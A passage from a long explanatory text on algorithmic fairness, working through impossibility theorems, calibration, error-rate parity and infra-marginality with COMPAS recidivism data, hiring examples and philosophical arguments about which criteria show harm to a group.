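*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides' figures could be right, because one follows from the other. Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. Of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend, and COMPAS flags 65% of them, or about 332. Precision of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives, so about 221 of the 490 defendants who do not reoffend are false positives, a rate of 45%. Of 1,000 White defendants, 390 reoffend, and COMPAS flags about 254 of them. About 169 of the 610 who do not reoffend are then false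 positives, a rate of 28%.

The same steps work for any group. With a base rate of p, the true positives are a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is precision, gives the false positives. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the condition, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

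If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds of having the condition. The only exceptions are a classifier with no false positives and one with no true positives.

A court that wants to change Black defendants' figures to match White defendants' can therefore match only two of the three. The table shows what happens to the third in the Broward data.

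| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, COMPAS as it is | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black defendants, matching precision and false positive rate | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, matching precision and false negative rate | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, matching both error rates | 23% | 48% | 70% |

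Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may be best in at least some cases, because equalizing precision and one error rate across groups can make the other error rate much worse.

The base rates behind this table are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Precision also falls, but the two error rates barely change, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. If the error inflated the odds of reoffending by the same factor in both groups, the corrected base rates would be about 42% and 31%. The groups' base rates would still differ, so the conflict between the measures would remain.

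### Which group gets more of each error

Chouldechova's identity implies that some rate must differ between the groups, but not which one. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that the direction of every gap is predictable under two assumptions. The first is that people with the same score are equally likely to have the condition in both groups, and that higher scores go with higher risk. The second is a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the share of one group with a given score, divided by the share of the other group with that score, keeps rising as the score rises.

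Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share flagged, a higher false positive rate, a lower false negative rate and a higher false omission rate. Its precision is at least as high as the other group's. This holds at every cut-off that flags some people and not others. COMPAS approximately meets both conditions, and its results follow this pattern on every measure. The diabetes models with a common 1.5% cut-off also missed a larger share of cases among White patients, who had the lower base rate.

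Camp also proves that either the false negative rates differ by a factor of at least the ratio of the groups' base rates, or the false positive rates differ by a factor of at least the ratio of the groups' shares of people without the condition. In Broward County those ratios are 1.31 and 1.25. The false negative rates differed by a factor of 1.70 and the false positive rates by a factor of 1.91.

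Chouldechova works out what such gaps do to punishment. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Then the average difference between the two groups' sentences is:

- among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the longest and shortest sentences times the gap in false positive rates
- among people who do reoffend, the difference between the longest and shortest sentences times the gap in false negative rates

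If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who don't reoffend get an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants who don't. Among reoffenders, the difference is 2.4 months. These gaps exist even though the tool's precision is nearly equal for the two groups.

Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among defendants with similar numbers of past offences, and among those facing only minor charges. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, past offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. She also applied sentence ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants. Black defendants would have received longer sentences on average at every level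 of seriousness except the highest, which had too few cases for a clear result. The same happened when sentences rose gradually with the score.

The gaps in error rates would have the opposite effect if people who were flagged got help. Some tools, including one that US federal courts use, pick out high-risk people for programmes meant to stop them reoffending. If such a tool had error rates like those of COMPAS, Black defendants would be more likely than White defendants to get a place, whether or not they were going to reoffend.

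### The same conflict in risk scores

A judge may look at a score without using any cut-off, so there may be no flags to compare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a theorem that covers this case. They ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
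- People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of people without it. Then:

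p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

x = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 60% in both Broward groups, x must be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The groups can have the same x only if they have the same odds, or if y is 100%, which makes x zero and every prediction right.

The equation also shows why the measures conflict. Unless the score is perfect, people with the condition average below 100%. For the group's average score to match its base rate, people without the condition must score far enough above zero to make up the shortfall. If people with the condition average the same score in both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a larger shortfall and a smaller share of people without the condition to make it up, so those people get higher scores on average.

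Almost no real screening programme can achieve perfect prediction, one of the two exceptions. The other, equal base rates, does occur, and then a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three requirements. That score is useless for screening, but more informative scores may also meet them, and Kleinberg and colleagues study how to find the most accurate one.

Selection-rate parity is part of the same conflict. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that if base rates differ, no score can have any two of these three properties unless it is perfect or carries no information: equal shares flagged at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and the same risk at each score in both groups. In the running example, equal error rates mean flagging 24% of the group with a 20% base rate and 52% of the group with a 60% base rate. The two shares would be equal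 only if the classifier were as likely to flag people without the condition as people with it.

The conflict is weaker at a single cut-off. A classifier could flag 30% of each Broward group with 60% precision, but it would find only 35% of Black reoffenders and 46% of White ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers found a similar conflict in school and employment testing, where a test could not meet several definitions of fairness at once.

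### A total that accuracy shrinks

The theorem establishes that some gap must exist, but not how large it must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for its size:

total unfairness = mean squared error × gap in group share

The left side of the equation adds up the gap in calibration and the gaps in average score among people with and without the condition. Each gap counts for more where there are more people and where the two groups are more evenly mixed. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 if they have the condition and 0 if they don't. The gap in group share is the group's share of the people with the condition minus its share of the people without it. The equation holds only if the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, but they don't need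 to be calibrated within each group.

In Broward County, Black defendants were 1,901 of the 2,867 reoffenders (66.3%) and 1,795 of the 3,283 people who did not reoffend (54.7%), a gap in group share of about 0.12. Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for classifiers, which assigns one risk to all flagged defendants (here 62%) and another to the rest (32%). The mean squared error is then 0.226 and the total is 0.0263. The table shows how COMPAS divides this total.

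| | Black rate minus White rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3.8 points | 0.0038 |
| False omission rate | 6.1 points | 0.0078 |
| True positive rate | 19.7 points | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 21.4 points | 0.0085 |
| Total | | 0.0263 |

The gaps in precision and the false omission rate are small in percentage points but make up 44% of the total. The error-rate gaps contribute less than their size suggests because a flag raises a defendant's estimated risk only from 32% to 62%.

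The total shrinks as the score becomes more accurate. A score that gives every defendant the average risk of 47% has no gap in error rates, because it is the same for everyone, but it understates the risk of Black defendants and overstates that of White defendants. Its total is 0.0289, all of it from miscalibration. A more informative score is higher on average for people who reoffend than for people who don't, and the total falls in proportion to the difference between the two averages. If they were 50 points apart, the total would be half of 0.0289. If they were 100 points apart, every score would be right and the total would be zero.

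With COMPAS flags, the two averages are only 9 points apart, so the total is 9% lower than it would be with no information about individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers the special case in which all the gaps are zero, which is possible only if the classifier makes no errors or the share is the same in both groups.

A designer who changes a score without changing its accuracy can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS data. When they gave their models more information, accuracy improved and total unfairness fell, as the equation predicts. When they used standard software to reduce one kind of gap, another kind tended to grow, and total unfairness rose because the models became less accurate.

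A small total does not guarantee small gaps. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a score that favours a group on one measure and disadvantages it on another can have a total near zero. The total is also small whenever one group is small. If Black defendants were 2% of the Broward defendants and the base rates stayed as they are, the gap in group share would be about 0.01, but the gaps each defendant faced could be as large as before.

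The conflict also depends partly on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose instead that the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as the share of a loan that a borrower fails to repay. A lender knows only whether it is above or below one half, and predicts 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and borrowers with the same outcome get the same prediction whatever their group, even though the average outcome is 0.70 in one group and 0.30 in the other and the predictions are far from perfect. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility returns if one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and any two borrowers' predictions differ by no more than their outcomes do. The example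 breaks the second condition, because borrowers with outcomes of 0.49 and 0.51 get predictions of 0.25 and 0.75.

### Longer lists of criteria

Any two of the familiar criteria conflict, but replacing them with a longer list of narrower checks would not certify that a classifier is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list can do so, even when base rates are equal. Each check compares the two groups' averages of some quantity, such as the share of people with scores above 50%. The groups can match on every listed quantity and still have different data, in which case they differ on some quantity that is not on the list. For example, a programme could flag equal shares of two groups at cut-offs of 20%, 50% and 80% but unequal shares at 65%.

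The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness, and the check that fails may be a mathematical construction that nobody would care about. If the checks are well chosen, the undetected difference also shrinks as the list grows. In the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the best two checks.

Matsui Smola and Smola use the same reasoning to derive an approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. If a calibrated score passes the best m checks for equal error rates, the average difference between the scores and the outcomes can be no more than:

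1 ÷ (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates)

For the 12-point gap in Broward County, this limit rules nothing out until the list has about 275 checks. With fewer checks, the limit is above 0.5, and the average difference for a calibrated score is never more than 0.5 anyway.

### How much room small gaps leave

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that nearly meets their three requirements must be close to one of the two exceptions. The more inequality people tolerate, the further the score can be from an exception. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points.

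Replacing precision with accuracy makes the conflict mild. If two groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, their accuracy differs by the gap in base rates times the difference between those two rates. When base rates are 20 points apart and each measure may differ by up to 5 points between groups, three-quarters of all possible pairs of error rates are acceptable.

They had no simple formula for precision, so they rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and counted the possible combinations by computer. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, they found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible if the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the number was highest when both rates were near 50%.

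The Broward base rates should be a favourable case because they are 12 points apart and close to 50%. The table shows a test of this with a tolerance of 5 points and the White defendants' results unchanged.

| | White defendants | Black defendants, COMPAS as it is | Black defendants, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% | 28.4% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% | 52.5% |
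| Precision | 59.1% | 63.0% | 63.9% |

The court could bring the two groups within 5 points of each other on all three measures, but only just. It would need a higher cut-off for Black defendants. It would probably also have to make some decisions at random, because a higher cut-off alone would raise precision for Black defendants too far above precision for White defendants. These changes would cut the false positive rate for Black defendants by more than a third and almost double the share of Black reoffenders that the tool missed.

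Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable solutions in five real datasets, allowing at most 70% of flags to be correct. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 24% for men and 21% for women, they found solutions whatever share of people they flagged. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they found none. The search used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to flag, so the solutions it found are mathematically possible, but a model that has to predict the outcomes might not reach them.

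*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's output to get as close as possible to selection-rate parity, error-rate parity and predictive parity together. In the experiments, the method improved fairness on the different definitions at once and reduced the model's performance only slightly.

The conflict between equal error rates and equal shares flagged is also small when base rates are close. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the gap in shares flagged, plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps, is at least the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. For a classifier as informative as COMPAS, this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points in Broward County, while the actual gaps add up to 45. Most of the disparity therefore comes from applying one cut-off to a calibrated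 score, and a court willing to give up equal precision could remove that part.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid part of the conflict by requiring that the score be calibrated within groups and that the flags produced by a single cut-off on it have equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires groups to have equal average scores among cases and among non-cases, while Reich and Vijaykumar require only that equal shares of each group's cases, and of its non-cases, score above the cut-off.

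They prove that a calibrated score with a cut-off of t can produce a given set of flags exactly when, in every group, precision is at least t and the false omission rate is below t. The simplest such score gives each flagged person their group's precision and each unflagged person their group's false omission rate. If the running example's classifier screened groups with base rates of 20% and 50%, flagged people would score 67% in the first group and 89% in the second, and unflagged people would score 5% and 18%. A single cut-off of 20% would then reproduce the classifier's flags, so the error rates would still be the same in both groups.

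This condition is almost the same as the test for whether a classifier helps a group, except that the cut-off replaces the break-even risk. The base rates must therefore fall within the same range, and no cut-off works for both the group with a 2% base rate and the group with a 60% base rate.

Reich and Vijaykumar's method looks for the most accurate score that meets the condition. When they applied it to the Broward data with a cut-off of 54%, it removed the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The method has to change some people's scores at random, so two defendants with identical records can end up on opposite sides of the cut-off.

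They also tried a looser version on loans, which required calibrated scores and equal true positive rates but let the false positive rates differ. The data came from the US Census Bureau survey that Reich later used to study affirmative information.

| | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
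| Calibrated score with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive information | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equal true positive rates raised the lender's losses by about 3%, and keeping the score calibrated as well did not raise them further. Leaving out sensitive information raised losses by 14% and made it harder for creditworthy people in both groups to get a loan.

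This method does not settle the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, because Northpointe's defence was that COMPAS had equal precision. When base rates differ, flags with equal error rates must have unequal precision. In Broward County, a flag would then be stronger evidence of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a White one.

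## Which fairness criteria tell us that a group is being harmed?

None of the four common fairness criteria (selection-rate parity, error-rate parity, predictive parity and calibration within groups) is enough on its own to show whether a classifier harms a group. They all compare one group with another, but to detect harm we have to compare the group's results under the classifier with the results of flagging nobody and of flagging everybody. That comparison depends on the break-even risk, t, which appears in none of the criteria.

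### The running example under each criterion

At t = 20%, the classifier in the running example harms the 2% and 60% groups. The 2% group would do better if nobody were flagged, and the 60% group would do better if everybody were. The table compares the classifier with the best policy for each group.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, classifier | 11% | 24% | 52% |
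| Share flagged, best policy | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| True positive rate, classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate, best policy | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate, classifier | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate, best policy | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Precision, classifier | 14% | 67% | 92% |
| Precision, best policy | no flags | 67% | 60% |
| Net benefit, classifier | −0.0085 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
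| Net benefit, best policy | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The classifier satisfies error-rate parity exactly, while the best policy violates it almost as much as possible. The classifier also comes closer to selection-rate parity, with a gap of 41 points between the highest and lowest shares flagged, compared with 100 for the best policy. Predictive parity counts against the classifier, but it would do so whichever group was harmed, and even if none was.

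If the next step becomes less harmful and t falls from 20% to 10%, the 2% group now gains from the classifier, because 14% of its flagged members have the condition. Only the 60% group would then do better without the classifier. If t rises to 30%, the 60% group gains and the 2% group loses. The shares flagged, error rates and precision are the same at all three values of t, so nothing calculated from them alone can identify the harmed group.

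Flagging an equal share of each group can harm one of them even if the classifier never misses a case. If it flagged 24% of the 2% group, as it does in the 20% group, at most 20 of the 240 people flagged per 1,000 would have the condition. At t = 20%, the false positives, at least 220 of them, would cancel out at least 55 true positives, so the group would lose the equivalent of at least 35 true positives per 1,000 people.

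Equal precision gives some protection because, if t is the same for every group, the classifier beats flagging nobody either in all groups or in none. But it can still miss too many cases. Suppose a different classifier flags 240 people per 1,000 in both the 20% group and the 60% group, and 160 of the 240 have the condition in each. The two groups then have the same share flagged, the same precision and the same net benefit, 0.14. Yet 440 of the 760 unflagged people in the 60% group have the condition, and flagging everybody would have given that group a net benefit of 0.50. Requiring equal false omission rates as well would prevent this, because both limits on t would then be the same in every group, and a classifier that helped one group would help them all.

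Calibration within groups comes closest to guaranteeing that no group is harmed, because a single cut-off at the break-even risk then gives every group the best result the score allows. A cut-off in the wrong place can still cause harm. In the running example, flagged people in the 2% group have a risk of 14%. If a hospital turned the flags into calibrated risks and acted on everyone above 10% when the break-even risk was 20%, it would still act on these people and do the group exactly the same harm as before.

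A decision-maker can also discriminate with a calibrated score by ignoring information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a default risk below 20%. In one neighbourhood 30% of applicants default, whatever their race, and in the other 5% do. A score based on neighbourhood alone is calibrated for Black and White applicants, and the bank refuses everyone in the first neighbourhood. But if the bank looked at incomes, it would find that half of those people have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live there, the bank refuses people who would have qualified on their incomes, and they make up 40% of all Black applicants and 10% of all White applicants.

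Many researchers use a weaker definition of calibration, under which people with the same score must have the same risk in every group, even if the score doesn't equal that risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk meets this definition. A hospital that used this score to treat the highest-scoring patients would treat the healthiest people in every group.

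### Clear cases and borderline cases

Precision and error rates are averages that include many people far from the cut-off, but only the borderline cases show whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The legal scholar Ian Ayres discussed it in 2002 as a flaw in tests for discrimination.

One such test, the outcome test, uses the results of decisions to infer the standard applied to each group. Under this test, if police find drugs less often when they search drivers from one group, that indicates they search that group on weaker suspicion. By the same reasoning, if an employer's hires from one group do worse at the job, the employer must have held that group to a lower standard.

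This inference can point the wrong way. Suppose an employer accurately estimates each applicant's chance of doing a job well. It hires northerners with at least a 50% chance but requires 60% of southerners. There are 1,000 applicants from each region:

- **Northerners:** 400 have a 90% chance, 100 have a 55% chance and 500 have a 10% chance.
- **Southerners:** 100 have a 90% chance, 200 have a 60% chance, 200 have a 55% chance and 500 have a 10% chance.

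| | Northerners | Southerners | Southerners, if the cut-off were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Hires who do the job badly | 17% | 30% | 36% |
| Capable applicants rejected | 11% | 43% | 14% |
| Lowest chance among those hired | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The employer rejects 200 southerners who are as promising as northerners it hires. But southern hires fail almost twice as often as northern ones, so a customer who sees only the people hired might conclude that the employer favours southerners. If the employer treated southerners equally, their failure rate would rise to 36%, and they would look even more favoured. It would have to hire about 130 southerners instead of 300 for southern hires to fail only as often as northern ones.

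In this example, the share of capable applicants rejected correctly shows which group is harmed, but error rates are also averages, and they can differ between groups under an even-handed rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a model to predict violent reoffending in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. The model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, giving a reoffender a higher score than a non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among White defendants. But with a single cut-off, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, because more of them had risks above the cut-off.

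A group's false positive rate can even fall when the group is treated worse. The researchers deliberately blurred the Black defendants' scores by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rate fell, and it matched the White rate once the scores were barely better than chance, at 57%. More arrests can also lower the rate. Suppose a court detains 200 of the 800 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. If police begin arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in another 200 who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20% even though the court has not treated anyone better.

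To avoid infra-marginality, an investigator has to compare people close to the cut-off, such as the least promising northerner and least promising southerner hired. This requires a reliable estimate of each person's chances, which outsiders rarely have. The comparison also shows only whether both groups face the same standard, and even a shared standard can harm either group if it is too low or too high.

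### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal precision and unequal error rates need not be unfair at all. The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. An algorithm that predicts coin flips from the known bias of each coin is perfectly fair.
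3. That algorithm can violate every statistical criterion except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of the other criteria. Hedden lists eleven in all, including the ones discussed here.

In the example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B at random. The algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Room A happens to have 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

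| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins landing heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions that are correct | 80% | 60% |

The two rooms have the same base rate but differ on every other measure because room A has clearer cases. In the COMPAS case, by contrast, unequal base rates cause the conflict between criteria. The coin algorithm violates error-rate parity but harms neither room. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it does better in each room than predicting heads for everybody or for nobody, which would be right half the time. Satisfying error-rate parity doesn't rule out harm, since the running example satisfies it and harms a group.

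Hedden argues only briefly for calibration, saying that if a score of 60% meant a different risk in each room, people would be treated differently because of their room. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and suggests that fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership. But the two requirements can conflict. If the coins had no labels, and every coin had a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B, the only calibrated prediction would depend on the room. In that case, Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership. Anyone deciding whether to include race in a diabetes model faces the same choice.

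Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has suffered oppression for being in room A, and the room does not affect how a coin lands. Real groups with equal base rates also probably have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. This is right, but it leaves open how often unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness, and Hedden allows that they can be evidence of it.

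### Defences of error rates

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) argues that the coin example is the wrong model for predictions about people. It summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, arguing that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, but a defendant's risk score describes how often other people with similar records reoffended, so it can be accurate on average and still mislead about the defendant.

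This matters most for people whose groups have been disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes David Gray Grant's argument that people in these groups often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it, because living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default. The entry also discusses Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably reducing accuracy for others. Unlike the parity criteria, this condition would apply to the redlining bank, because it compares the model with a better one that the designers could build.

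Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends error rates as a measure of fairness with a different argument. She argues that precision concerns what to believe about a flagged person, while fairness usually concerns how to act, which depends on the stakes as well as on beliefs. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case, where the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, but acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Hellman concludes that equal precision is a poor measure of fairness.

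Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If courts applied that ratio to White defendants and a less protective one to Black defendants, Hellman argues, they would in effect be using two standards of proof. For COMPAS, the ratio of error rates is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, which seems to show that the tool gives less weight to wrongly flagging a Black defendant than to wrongly flagging a White one.

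Hellman herself explains why this appearance can mislead. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, courts would release far more people for each conviction than if police arrested only strong suspects, even with the same standard of proof. This is another case of infra-marginality, because the ratio depends on how the strength of evidence varies across the group, while Blackstone's principle concerns one person, given the strength of the evidence about them. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm applies the same standard in both rooms. In the running example, it is 0.5 in all three groups, although the classifier harms two of them.

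For this reason, Hellman treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion, not proof. A court that finds one has reason to check whether its data are biased and whether the score compounds an earlier injustice, such as poor schooling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reached a similar position in 2025. They argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio as initial evidence that someone does not.

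The two kinds of measure in this dispute are easy to confuse because they sound alike. Even the encyclopedia defines the false positive rate as the share of *flagged* people who were wrongly flagged, which is one minus precision. By that definition, the COMPAS rate would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants, whereas ProPublica found a higher rate for Black defendants.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think the right criterion depends on the case. They start from a philosophical definition of discrimination as treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a kind of act that leaves members of the group worse off. In one example, a recommendation system's uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off, and they argue that this is discrimination. In another, a decision-maker's scores are also uncalibrated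 but have equal error rates, so neither group is worse off than the other, and they argue that this is not discrimination.

As the second case shows, equal error rates can establish that nobody in the running example is treated worse than a similar person in another group. Members of the 2% group can still complain that the classifier does them more harm than good, because so few of them have anything to gain from it.

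### Base-rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion, base-rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), Eva explains that a difference in treatment needs a proportional difference in the relevant trait to justify it. Under this criterion, it would also be unfair to give women and men similar risk scores if women reoffend much less often. Eva leaves open whether to compare the gaps by subtraction or as ratios.

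A score that is calibrated within groups always meets base rate tracking, because each group's average score equals its base rate. But a score can meet this criterion without being calibrated. If a hospital's risk scores were 10 percentage points too high for everyone, the differences between groups' average scores would still match the differences between their base rates. With a treatment threshold of t = 20%, the hospital would treat people whose true risk was only 12%, and treatment would leave them worse off on average. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weaker criterion also conflicts with error-rate parity except in trivial cases.

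Base-rate tracking, which compares the gap in flag rates with the gap in base rates, is a poor test of whether flags harm a group. In the running example, the groups' base rates are 2% and 60%, a gap of 58 points. The best policy flags nobody in the first group and everybody in the second, a gap of 100 points. The harmful classifier's gap is 41 points, which is closer to the base-rate gap.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) describes Eva's example of an algorithm that scores drivers by credit rating. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the score is unfavourable to the old drivers. At a score of 10%, the error favours the old drivers by an equal amount. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to old drivers overall. Hu objects that an old driver with good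 credit is still treated worse than a young driver with good credit.

It is also open to question whether fairness requires treating people differently when they pose different risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that airports screen everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and that many people think this is fairer than screening only some passengers' bags.

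### Calibrated for which groups?

Hu mainly disputes an argument for calibration made by Hedden and many others, that a score calibrated by race means the same thing for a Black person as for a White person. She replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In her example, everyone in the table has a score of 8, and the eight combinations of race, age and sex are equally common.

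| Group | Share who have the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Black people | 80% |
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| 35-year-olds | 80% |
| Men | 92.5% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Emily is a 20-year-old White woman with a score of 8. Her risk appears to be 80% if we look at her race or her age, 67.5% if we look at her sex, and 70% if we look at all three. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference class problem. Calibration by race solves this problem only if race is the right group for every individual, which is very unlikely. An imperfect score can never be calibrated for every possible group, since one of those groups is all the people it gets wrong. Someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need the assurance of calibration.

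The choice of groups also determines who appears to be harmed. Suppose the break-even risk is 75%. Acting on everyone with a score of 8 benefits Black people, White people and both age groups on average, but harms women. An audit by race and age alone would not reveal the harm to women.

Hu's argument is strongest against the claim that calibration guarantees fair treatment for individuals. It is weaker against using calibration to check whether a particular group gains on average, because that depends on the group's average risk, not Emily's. The check only has to cover the groups that matter, and statistics can't determine which those are.

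*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the whole debate is misdirected, because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best unclearly connected to what happens to people. Narayanan would look instead at the organisations that use the algorithm. The running example partly supports him, since the same rates can go with harm to either group depending on the next step. But once an organisation knows what the next step does to people, precision and the false omission rate show whether a group benefits.

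### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has long used the simplest measure, the share of each group selected. In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if it selects one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

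The employer who is harsher on southerners would fail the rule, because southerners' selection rate is 30% and northerners' is 50%, a ratio of 60%. The running example's classifier would also fail if it chose people for interviews, even though equally capable applicants would have the same chance of an interview in every group. The 20% group's selection rate would be only 46% of the 60% group's, and the group with the lower base rate would need a base rate of at least 45% to pass. A classifier that selected 24% of each group for interviews with 67% precision would pass, although it would miss 73% of the capable applicants in the 60% group and only 20% of those in the 20% group.

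The rule is practical because it needs very little information. An employer rarely finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done, so it can't calculate a true positive rate or a false omission rate, but it always knows how many people it hired.

Unequal selection rates have never been illegal in themselves. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well, whatever the company's motive. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out the test that courts now use for this kind of discrimination, known as disparate impact:

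1. The person suing shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
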